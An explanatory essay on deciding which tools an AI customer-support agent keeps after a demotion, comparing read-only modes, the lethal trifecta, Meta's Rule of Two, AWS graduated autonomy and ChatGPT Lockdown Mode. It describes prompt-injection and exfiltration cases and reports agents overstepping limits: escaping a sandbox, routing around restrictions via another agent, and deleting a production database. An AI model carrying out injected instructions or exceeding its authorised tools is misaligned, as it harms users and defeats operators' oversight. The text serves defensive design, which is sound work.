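# Which Capabilities an AI Agent Should Keep When Its Trust Level Is Lowered

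## What lowering an agent's trust level means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a file read, a database query or an email send, and a permission is something the surrounding system allows the agent to do. The agent's trust level is how much the operator, the person or organisation that runs it, currently lets it do unsupervised. Lowering that level, called a demotion, removes or narrows some permissions, and the agent carries on with the rest in a reduced mode. Some operators define numbered tiers of trust in advance, while others switch tools off when something looks wrong.

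Commercial products already include controls of this kind. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes the one in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy security chief. An administrator can disable every connection to other software at once, even in sessions already running. Two narrower settings withdraw access from chosen groups of staff, or disable only the write operations of a single connection. Clinton advises companies to plan all of these before they need them. Planning them means deciding which permissions an agent should keep, and a customer-support agent with six tools makes a convenient test case. It can:

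- read tickets, which people outside the company write;
- look up private customer records;
- open web pages;
- save notes to a memory that later sessions load;
- reply to customers;
- issue refunds.

### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness, not the model, runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Whatever the agent has read therefore stays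 in the prompt at later steps, at least until the harness condenses the history.

To issue a refund, the program also has to send the payment service a credential, such as a key or a token. The service checks the credential and normally receives none of the conversation. Some agents have their own accounts, and others use an employee's. When an agent that uses an employee's account is demoted, a service that receives only the employee's login cannot restrict the agent without also restricting the employee. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Cowork avoids this problem by giving each session a limited token that an administrator can revoke separately from the user's own.

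### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the central security problem of agents to models following instructions in whatever content reaches them, without being able to tell reliably where those instructions came from. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the model may carry them out. Willison named this attack prompt injection. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered. For the support agent, that includes tickets, web pages and probably parts of the customer records, since customers fill in some of those fields themselves.

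The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's text as data so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models may never get an equivalent, because nothing inside the model separates data from instructions. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them.

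Training has made the trick much harder. On a red-teaming benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, which it has since superseded. The rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, and an attacker could file a hundred support tickets. Cheaper models, which a busy support desk might well choose, can be far less resistant. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a comparison of 27 models in which the injected text presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the flagship models attempted that action in 19% of trials and the low-cost models in 60%.

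### Where a limit can sit

Suppose the operator wants the support agent to stop issuing refunds. The easiest way is to tell the model so in the prompt. This changes what the model tends to do, which may be enough under ordinary conditions. It is a weak defense against prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions reach the model through the same channel. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, therefore uses the prompt only to express intent, never to enforce a boundary. Codex uses the prompt in this way. When its sandbox settings change mid-conversation, Bolin explains, the program adds a message describing the new permissions. The message helps the model plan, while the sandbox enforces the permissions.

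The agent's own program can also enforce the rule, by dropping the refund tool from the model's list or inspecting each call before running it. Anthropic's developer documentation describes hooks, pieces of code that intercept, modify or block a call at this point. Many agents lack such a check. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, attribute the fault to merging two decisions, choosing an action and authorising it. Mellafe Zuvic found the same fault in the default settings of three public toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permissible. A refund tool on the list will therefore accept any well-formed amount the model supplies, up to whatever limit the service behind it applies.

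A check in ordinary code, against a policy the model cannot edit, does stop such calls. With this kind of check, Suresh and Gao recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.4 across two standard test suites. But the check has to meet two conditions that real products often break. First, its decision must not depend on a person or model that an attacker can persuade. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a privileged process that decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. Users approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Second, every way the agent could cause the same effect must pass through the check. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. Tools added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, have to enforce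 their own limits. An agent that can run code may also open a network connection that its program does not detect.

Limits on an agent are more reliable when the operating system and the network enforce them. A sandbox can put files out of reach, and a proxy can refuse every connection to an unapproved destination, whichever program attempts it. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that asked Claude, among routine set-up steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a classifier looking for anomalies had nothing to detect. Blocking the connection or making the file unreadable would have stopped the theft, however Claude interpreted the request.

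Finally, the service behind the tool can reject the request. If the agent's credential does not cover refunds, the payment provider rejects the refund even if the model requested it and the program let it through.

Only controls enforced by the operating system, the network or the service hold without further conditions when an attacker controls everything the model writes. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) apply that test to a whole system, which passes only if a fully hijacked agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it. Both work for a vendor of such controls, and their evidence is a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with a general credential could take all of them, while one whose credential covered only its sub-task could take 1.5 on average. The size of that gap reflects the size of the simulation. The useful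 result is that the number of actions open to the narrower agent does not grow when a company adds systems.

An enforced limit can still fail to prevent harm if it is in the wrong place. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's account key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy checked the destination, which was permitted, and allowed the upload. A network filter can often check little beyond the destination, so it can't distinguish a $10 refund from a $10,000 one. The payment service can reject the larger refund if someone has set a maximum there.

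### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Industry guidance favors this kind of control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies deploying agents use established, deterministic infrastructure-level controls, including least-privilege access.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing secure systems. An agent's job changes from one ticket to the next, so applying the principle strictly would mean setting its permissions for each task. For example, answering a question about opening hours requires neither access to customer records nor the ability to issue refunds. Some designs go as far as using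 object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name one resource and carry the right to use it.

Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, designers list what is allowed and refuse everything else, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a designer forgets to list an allowed action, a user is refused and complains, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through and perhaps nobody notices. For a demotion, this means listing the tools the agent keeps rather than the tools it loses. This matters in practice because MCP servers can change the tools they offer mid-conversation. A tool that appears after the demotion is blocked under a list of kept tools but allowed under a list of removed ones.

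Saltzer and Schroeder also sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and denial of use. Security engineers now call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. Every demotion reduces availability to some extent. A fraudulent refund is a failure of integrity, and a leaked customer record is a failure of confidentiality. Protecting one does not protect the other. The theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's exercise altered none of the employee's files, so a rule against altering them would not have prevented it.

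### Four reasons for a demotion

An operator may lower an agent's trust level because it makes mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order or interpreting a request too generously. No one causes these errors on purpose, and the most worrying are those that can't be undone. A sensible reduced mode therefore removes or caps refunds but still lets the agent read and draft. Imperfect safeguards are worth having against such mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a mechanism people can deliberately bypass is useful against accidents but of little value against attack. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, which catches about 83% of overeager actions, is an example of an imperfect but useful safeguard.

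Anthropic finds that its more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions, and it has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task. Clinton's team had an agent that investigated outages with read-only access to logs, a chat tool and the ability to draft documents. When the team replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else, the agent for the first time used the chat tool to ask a code-writing agent for a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live, but the agent had still obtained a repair it couldn't have made with its own tools. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests for this kind of overreach with a benchmark that leaves the unauthorised action technically possible, so that only the agent's own restraint prevents it.

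A contaminated session is a run in which the model has read untrusted content. The agent may have worked perfectly so far, and its credentials may be sound, but the attacker's text is now in the prompt and may determine any later tool call. David C endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's content. When the model reads a stranger's ticket, the rule removes the customer-records tool, even though the tool only reads, because a stranger may not browse other people's records. The agent could still be allowed to answer the stranger's own ticket. The mode for an agent that makes mistakes is nearly the reverse, since it would allow record look-ups as harmless but might block unsupervised replies.

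Things are worse if an attacker may have taken over the agent or copied its credentials. Shortening the agent's tool list doesn't stop the attacker from using a copied token on another machine, so the operator has to revoke the token at the service. Dantuluri and Sundi also recommend that tokens expire quickly and work only for the program that received them. The agent's memory is suspect too, because a note planted there by an injection loads again every time the agent restarts. Mellafe Zuvic adds the possibility of a backdoor in the model itself, which would produce tool calls that look just like injected ones. It is hard to name a tool that an agent in this state should obviously keep.

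The agent's environment may also become riskier while the agent stays as reliable as before. A hosted tool may change its behaviour after the operator approved it, refund fraud may surge, or nobody may be on duty overnight to check the agent's work. The operator can usually tell which tool the change affects and restrict only that tool, for example by lowering the refund limit until the fraud subsides.

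### A suspicious ticket

The support agent receives a ticket about a late parcel, and further down the ticket appears to contain instructions addressed to an AI system. The model has already read them. The operator does not know whether they affected the model, or whether an earlier, similar ticket left something in the agent's memory. The operator must now decide which of the six tools the agent should keep.

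The agent can easily go without issuing refunds for an hour, but its other capabilities are harder to decide on. Reading tickets is its job, but the instructions also came in through a ticket. It needs customer records to answer most questions, and those records are what a thief would want. Opening a web page brings in more untrusted text and sends a request to someone else's server. A saved note remains after the session ends. A reply goes to whoever wrote the ticket, who may be the attacker.

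## The case for keeping reads and removing writes

The usual answer is read-only mode, in which the agent keeps the tools that fetch information and loses the ones that change something outside itself. The support agent could still read tickets, customer records and web pages, but it could no longer save notes, send replies or issue refunds.

### Why remove writes first

Writes cause the damage that operators fear most. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a planning and chat-only mode, according to the software company Tessl. Clinton similarly advises companies that worry about losing a production database to remove the delete operation from the agent's tool list. He adds that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another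 way to delete things, so those general-purpose tools must be removed too.

Some writes are also irreversible. Nobody can unsend an email, and a company may never recover a refund it paid to the wrong person. A mistaken read usually wastes a little time. If the agent opens the wrong order, it can open the right one next, and the operator can later restore its permissions without first checking for damage. Codex's default advice fits this reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in version-controlled folders, where the user can recover earlier versions, and recommends read-only mode in other folders.

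The rule is also easy to state and to audit. An auditor can go down the tool list and check whether each tool changes anything outside the agent, without knowing the current task or judging what the model intends. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard label for tools that don't, `readOnlyHint`. According to the MCP project's blog, clients should assume a tool without the label can write, so a forgotten label removes a harmless tool rather than letting a dangerous one through. However, the tool's supplier sets the label, and a dishonest supplier can set it falsely.

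Finally, an agent that mostly reads can still do useful work. Clinton's outage investigator could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems, yet it found the root cause of an outage in a stack trace, the record of what a program was doing when it failed. The worst outcome the team could think of was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted chat channel. That assessment depended on the logs holding no personal data and on outsiders being unable to write to anything the agent read, and neither condition holds for the support agent.

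### Graduated autonomy

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a 2026 design from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the most detailed demotion scheme with read-only access as its lowest level. Every agent starts at that level and can be demoted back to it. AWS does not recommend read-only access as a permanent setting, because it leaves most of an agent's value unused.

The system gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five measures:

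- accuracy (25%), or whether tasks come out as expected;
- safety (20%), or whether the agent respects boundaries and keeps to its permitted tools;
- consistency (20%), or how stable its pattern of tool use is;
- compliance (20%), or whether it reasons before acting and follows guardrails;
- efficiency (15%), or whether it avoids needless retries and waste.

An average can hide a serious fault, since an agent with full marks on the other four measures and zero for safety would still score 80, enough for the second-highest tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier regardless of its total score. Operators' decisions also limit the safety score, which cannot exceed 70 if they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes.

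The score places the agent in one of four tiers. The last two columns follow from AWS's rules for moving between them.

| Tier | Score range | Permissions | Enters at | Leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only; two tools visible | Every new agent starts here | – |
| 2, supervised | 41–70 | Adds writes; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| 3, trusted | 71–90 | Can execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
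| 4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

An agent cannot skip the first tier by doing well on tests. To move up a tier, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent enters the 71–90 tier at 76 and stays there until its score drops below 71. Without this margin, an agent whose score hovers around 71 could gain and lose permissions every few actions.

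The system lowers the agent's tier as soon as safety falls below its minimum or a check detects a prompt injection. The check looks for known injection phrases, and a single match blocks the tool call and reduces the agent's score. An attacker who words the instructions differently may get past the check, and AWS presents it as a fast first filter, not a complete defense.

AWS does not specify how many tiers an agent drops when it is demoted. An agent that dropped only from tier 4 to tier 3 after encountering an injection could still execute and modify things. The accompanying policy suggests a larger drop, because on demotion the system re-applies the tier 1 rule, which blocks writing, executing and deleting.

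The injection check runs inside the agent's own process, but the tier limits are enforced by a gateway between the agent and its tools, which every MCP call must pass through. The system looks up the agent's tier on each call, so a demotion takes effect on the next one. The gateway then checks the call against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides all rules permitting it. The system can therefore demote an agent by adding one forbidding rule, without anyone having to track down the permissions the agent has accumulated. The gateway also removes the blocked tools from the list given to the model.

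A demoted agent might get around its limits by asking a more trusted agent to act for it, as Clinton's outage investigator did when it got a repair from a code-writing agent. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If a support agent in tier 1 asks a payments agent in tier 4 for a refund, the refund counts as a tier 1 action and the gateway blocks it.

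The rule for promoting an agent out of tier 1 is less convincing. An agent in tier 1 can only read and list, so the 50 actions that earn its promotion include no writes. They show that it looks things up reliably, which is weak evidence that it will refund the right order. Two safeguards partly make up for this: humans approve high-risk actions in tier 2, and the system inserts test cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic. AWS reports no deployment results and offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, so it is unclear how well they separate reliable agents from unreliable ones.

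### Read-only modes in coding agents

Coding agents already have modes that allow reading but restrict writing. In "ask" mode, the agent answers questions about code without editing it. In "plan" mode, it studies the code, proposes a change and starts work once the user approves. Some products enforce these limits in software, while others only instruct the model to follow them, and users can't tell which from the mode's name.

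Codex has a read-only mode and a separate Plan mode. In read-only mode, the operating system prevents the commands Codex runs from writing, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. Codex can ask the user for permission to edit a file, run a command or reach the network, but an operator can turn those requests off for unattended runs, so that Codex can only read. In Plan mode, only the prompt restrains the model, although it almost always complies in practice, as Vaughan explained in *Planning Mode in Practice* (March 2026). An early-2026 version of that prompt, OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, allowed tests and builds that write to caches, provided they did not change the project's tracked files. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for users who want to plan without any changes.

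Claude Code has moved from telling the model not to edit files while planning towards blocking the edits. In December 2025, *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* described a mode in which the model kept its file-writing tools but received recurring reminders not to use them. The author had expected the tools to become read-only. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a setting that skips nearly all checks. Shell commands are harder to sort because the same command line can read or write. Depending on the settings, either a classifier reviews them or the program asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

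Google's Gemini CLI enforces its planning mode with a list of allowed tools. According to Google's *Plan Mode*, these include reading files, searching, asking the user questions and writing plan files in a single folder. Approvals that the user gave in other modes do not carry over. An operator designing a demotion would want the same, so that earlier permissions do not survive it. In unattended runs, however, the program automatically approves the agent's request to leave Plan Mode, then switches to "YOLO mode", in which it carries out the plan without asking anyone. A limit that the agent can lift for itself is not much use as a demotion, even if the software enforces it strictly until then. Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*.

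Other products vary just as much:

- **Windsurf.** Windsurf's *Cascade Modes* lists all tools as enabled in Plan mode, and the agent can switch itself to the mode for writing code when it detects that the user is ready. Ask mode has search tools only.
- **Cursor.** Cursor's *Ask mode* describes a mode that explores code without editing it. Its Plan mode is weaker: in a support thread, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, staff conceded that it does not reliably keep to its read-only limits, especially in long conversations.
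- **Continue.** The mode in Continue's *What is Plan mode?* removes the built-in tools that write but keeps every MCP tool, including any that write.
- **GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code.** Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* describes an Ask agent that can read the workspace but never writes or executes anything.

Most of these modes exist for a cooperative user who wants to see a plan before any code changes. A model that nearly always follows its instructions is good enough for that. An operator who has stopped trusting an agent needs one of the enforced modes, set up so that only a person can switch it off.

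Figures on how many people choose read-only access are rare, but GitHub has one for its MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories, issues and other GitHub data. *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (Morrow, 2026) reports that about 17% of users enable the server's read-only mode, which offers only the tools that carry the `readOnlyHint` label. Morrow, who leads the server's development, also found that most people never changed the defaults, so 17% is a respectable share for an optional setting. The other 83% did not necessarily give their agents write access, because the server can also hide tools that a user's access token does not cover. The figure describes how people set up their agents and doesn't measure how often operators switch to read-only after something has gone wrong.

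### The support agent in read-only mode

With the suspicious ticket in its prompt, the support agent can still look up the late parcel, work out what happened and suggest a reply for a member of staff to send. It cannot issue a refund. It also cannot save a note, so the instructions in the ticket cannot carry over to later sessions through its memory. Under AWS's version of the rule, the operator would have to drop one more tool, since tier 1 shows the agent only two. The obvious choice would be the tool for reading web pages, because most customers' questions concern their own orders.

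Read-only access suits an agent that has been making mistakes. It can no longer refund the wrong order, and a wrong diagnosis does no harm until somebody acts on it. Staff still have to check the agent's advice, and they may do so less carefully when most of it is right. AWS pairs demotion for poor safety with reinstalling the last version of the agent that passed its tests. If a change to the prompt or the tool definitions caused the errors, this also removes the cause.

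When the agent's environment has become riskier, how well read-only mode fits depends on where the risk lies. It prevents unsupervised refunds during a wave of fraud, or overnight when nobody is checking. But it also stops replies and notes, which a lower refund limit would still allow. If the operator is worried about a hosted look-up tool whose behaviour has changed, read-only mode leaves that tool available to the agent.

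If an attacker takes over the agent, read-only mode prevents fraudulent refunds through the gateway, but the attacker can still read every customer record the agent can look up. Read-only mode also does nothing about a copied credential.

Untrusted content is the biggest problem for this argument, which assumes that reads are harmless. `readOnlyHint` records whether a tool modifies its environment, which covers integrity but not confidentiality, so looking up a customer's address gets the same label as looking up the weather. A separate MCP label, `openWorldHint`, marks tools that deal with outside parties, but a filter that checks only for reads ignores it. AWS lowers an agent's tier when it detects an injection, but even a drop to tier 1 could still leave the agent with the customer-records tool, which David C's rule would remove first. If the agent has also kept its web tool, the attacker's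 instructions can direct it to a server that the attacker runs.

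## The case for cutting off outside communication

Read-only mode restricts tools individually, according to whether each one changes anything. Another approach is to consider what the tools make possible together. Looking up a customer's address is harmless if nothing can leave the company, as is opening a web page when the session holds no customer data. But an agent that can do both can send the address to a stranger whose instructions it has read. On this view, lowering an agent's trust level should break the combination, usually by removing its means of reaching outsiders.

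### The lethal trifecta

Willison named the dangerous combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can tell it to fetch private data and send it to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration. Removing any one of the three elements prevents exfiltration.

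The security firm General Analysis described a case similar to the support agent, recounted by Willison, in which a single MCP server supplied all three elements. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets through the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. One ticket contains instructions to copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket's message thread. The assistant can do this because its database account bypasses the rules that normally hide the table, and the attacker then only has to open the ticket to read the tokens.

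The data left through a write to the database, so Supabase's read-only setting would have blocked that route. Here, read-only mode and the trifecta lead to the same setting. They lead to different settings when an agent can reach outsiders through a tool classed as a read, such as the support agent's web tool.

Willison considers outside communication by far the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making the system much less useful. An agent without private data can do little for its owner. Untrusted content can arrive by too many routes to block them all, and the support agent has to read it to do its job. Willison has collected dozens of reported exploits of this kind, against ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and others, and vendors usually fixed them by closing the route by which the data left.

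By the time an operator reacts to a suspicious ticket, the model has read it and may already have looked up several customers. Removing the customer-records tool prevents further look-ups but leaves the earlier results in the prompt. The operator can still keep the agent from sending those results anywhere by cutting off outside communication.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harms other than data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

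- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta modelled the rule partly on one that the Chromium browser project has published since 2019. Chromium's developers avoid combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same piece of code. Under both rules, the designer chooses which property to give up.

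Meta illustrates the choice with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, so that the message never reaches the model, or can give it no access to real private data. The designer can also let the bot keep access to the whole inbox but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

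An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate in exchange for access to internal systems. This is a planned demotion, and the agent cannot switch back.

The important difference between Meta's rule and the trifecta is that the rule also covers an agent's ability to "change state". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a programming-language approach to confining agents, divides the real harm from prompt injection into two kinds, private data reaching an unauthorised destination and untrusted content triggering an unauthorised action. The trifecta covers only the first kind. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule for covering the second as well.

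Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe, when that pair can do harm even without private data or sensitive systems. In a minor case from January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers embarrassed the company by getting the bot to swear on command. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

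The rule also offers little protection against an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems with little human intervention, provided that filters keep out untrusted content. Replit's agent deleted a live database without an attacker's involvement, and an agent that satisfied the Rule of Two could do the same.

### The suspicious ticket under each rule

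The support agent has already read the ticket, so its session contains untrusted content. If the operator wants the agent to keep looking up customers, the trifecta requires removing its ability to communicate with the outside, and the Rule of Two requires removing its ability to change state as well.

| Tool | Read-only mode | Trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Keep | Keep | Keep |
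| Look up customer records | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Open web pages | Keep | Remove or restrict | Remove or restrict |
| Save notes | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Reply to customers | Remove | Remove | Only with approval |
| Issue refunds | Remove | Keep | Only with approval |

Under the trifecta, the agent keeps its ability to issue refunds because a fraudulent refund takes money rather than data. The operator would still have to check what the recipient sees, since the agent could put a customer's address in the refund message if the tool accepts free text.

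Saved notes are a problem for any rule applied one session at a time. Under the trifecta, the agent may save a note because nobody outside can read it, but the note can carry the attacker's text into a later session in which the agent opens no tickets. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because its context window is empty. For the support agent, a new session is a fresh start only if the operator first clears or checks the agent's memory.

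The agent can keep a restricted web tool. In September 2025 Anthropic released a web-fetching tool for developers that opens only addresses already present in the conversation, so the model cannot compose an address with private data in it. Willison considers this strong protection against common attacks, but he notes that the permitted addresses can come from messages and tool results, which may contain untrusted content. The travel assistant in Meta's example is stricter and opens only addresses returned by trusted sources.

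If the operator removed access to private data instead, the agent would lose customer records under the trifecta but could keep replies, web pages and refunds. Under the Rule of Two it would also lose refunds, because the payment service is a sensitive system. Under either rule, the operator would need to start a new session and limit the agent to the stranger's own ticket, since other customers' tickets are private too.

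### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is the most complete deployed example of cutting off communication. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and for times when a user will accept fewer features for more protection.

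The mode targets the last stage of a data theft, the request that carries the data out. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, it makes these changes:

- **Web browsing** uses only cached pages, so results may be stale or missing.
- **Images** from the web are unavailable, and ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary responses.
- **Deep research**, which compiles reports from many sources, is off.
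- **Agent mode**, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- **Canvas**, a workspace for writing and code, cannot give generated code network access, even with the user's approval.
- **File downloads** for data analysis are off.

The mode still lets ChatGPT read untrusted content, including cached web pages. A cached page can contain an injection just as a live one can, but ChatGPT reads the copy without sending a request beyond OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing. Users can still upload files for the same reason, since uploads bring material in without sending anything out. Memory, image generation and conversation sharing also remain available.

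Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a company that puts its staff in the mode has to restrict its coding agents separately. OpenAI labels Codex's network access "Elevated Risk" and lets developers limit it to a list of approved domains.

Personal users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. In company-managed workspaces, an administrator assigns people to a Lockdown Mode role, whose restrictions override permissions granted by other roles. AWS's deny rules override permissions in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode disables the other.

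### Ranking actions by who can see the result

Connected apps, such as email or a document store, are harder to restrict because people need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and app writes that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which actions to allow. OpenAI ranks these actions for them by risk of exfiltration, and the ranking differs noticeably from a division into reads and writes.

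| App action | OpenAI's risk level | In read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read in an untrusted app | High | Allowed |
| Write in an untrusted app | High | Blocked |
| Write in a trusted app, with broad or uncertain visibility | High | Blocked |
| Write in a trusted app, visible only to trusted people | Medium, but above a read | Blocked |
| Read in a trusted app | Medium | Allowed |
| Search of an index managed by administrators | Medium | Allowed |

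OpenAI treats a read in a trusted app as less dangerous than a write because a read has no side effect, meaning a change outside the agent caused by a tool call. This leaves an outsider nothing to observe, so the read is a poor sink, or place for stolen data to go. OpenAI still does not rate it as low risk, because it can be a source of data that leaves by another route.

OpenAI ranks reads in untrusted apps higher than some writes. It does not explain why, but a search sends its terms to whoever runs the app. An attacker who controls those terms through an injection can include private data in them.

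A write's risk ranking depends on who can see the result. Suppose the support agent's ticket system allows both public replies and comments that only staff can read. A public reply is high risk because it goes to the person who wrote the suspicious ticket. A staff comment is medium risk, and the agent could use one to pass its findings on the late parcel to a colleague. Read-only mode would block both the reply and the comment.

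It can be hard to tell who will see the effects of an agent's write. A shared channel may include contractors, or a staff comment may trigger an email to the customer. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor can't see its effects.

The ranking measures only the risk of exfiltration. Deleting a customer database might be visible only to staff, which would place it in the medium category. An operator worried about mistakes or fraud needs a separate limit on such actions.

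### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model through cached pages and uploaded files and make its answers wrong. At a support desk, an agent that can't reply to customers or issue refunds might still tell an employee that an attacker is owed $500. If the employee trusts the summary and pays, the attacker gets the money even though the agent made no forbidden call.

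OpenAI also does not guarantee that data won't leak. It lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. An administrator might approve one app for reading personnel files and another for posting to a project channel. Each approval is reasonable in isolation, but together they would give a prompt injection both data to take and a place to send it. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to workplace software, is built around this kind of chain, in which hostile text enters when the agent reads from one service and causes harm when the agent writes to another.

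Even with the listed features switched off, another part of the product may still be able to reach the network. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found a fault in another ChatGPT feature that let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026.

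### A partial cut compared with detection

The main alternative is to leave the agent's permissions unchanged and try to catch the injections. *AgentRedBench* argues that wide adoption requires agents that can reliably handle untrusted content from any service. Such an agent would be more useful than one in Lockdown Mode, and models have become much more resistant to injections.

But even a filter that stops 99% of attempts would give someone who files 100 tickets a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt were independent. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper described by Willison, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Its 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attacks adapted to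 each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers, recruited through a competition with 500 participants, defeated all 12.

Lockdown Mode's restrictions are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies them in the same way whatever the model has read. Willison (2026) considers this their crucial advantage, because they don't depend on the judgment of an AI system that an attacker could fool. Rewording an injection does not turn live browsing back on. The code can have faults, as Check Point showed, but engineers can repair a specific fault, whereas a classifier that misses 1% of attacks has no single fault to repair.

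An operator can let a detector decide when to cut off communication, but then an injection that the detector misses never triggers the cut. Lockdown Mode avoids this problem because it is already on when the hostile text arrives. The support desk noticed one suspicious ticket but may have missed others, so it has the same reason to restrict replies and web access in every session that combines strangers' tickets with customer records.

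## The case for keeping only narrow permissions tied to the task

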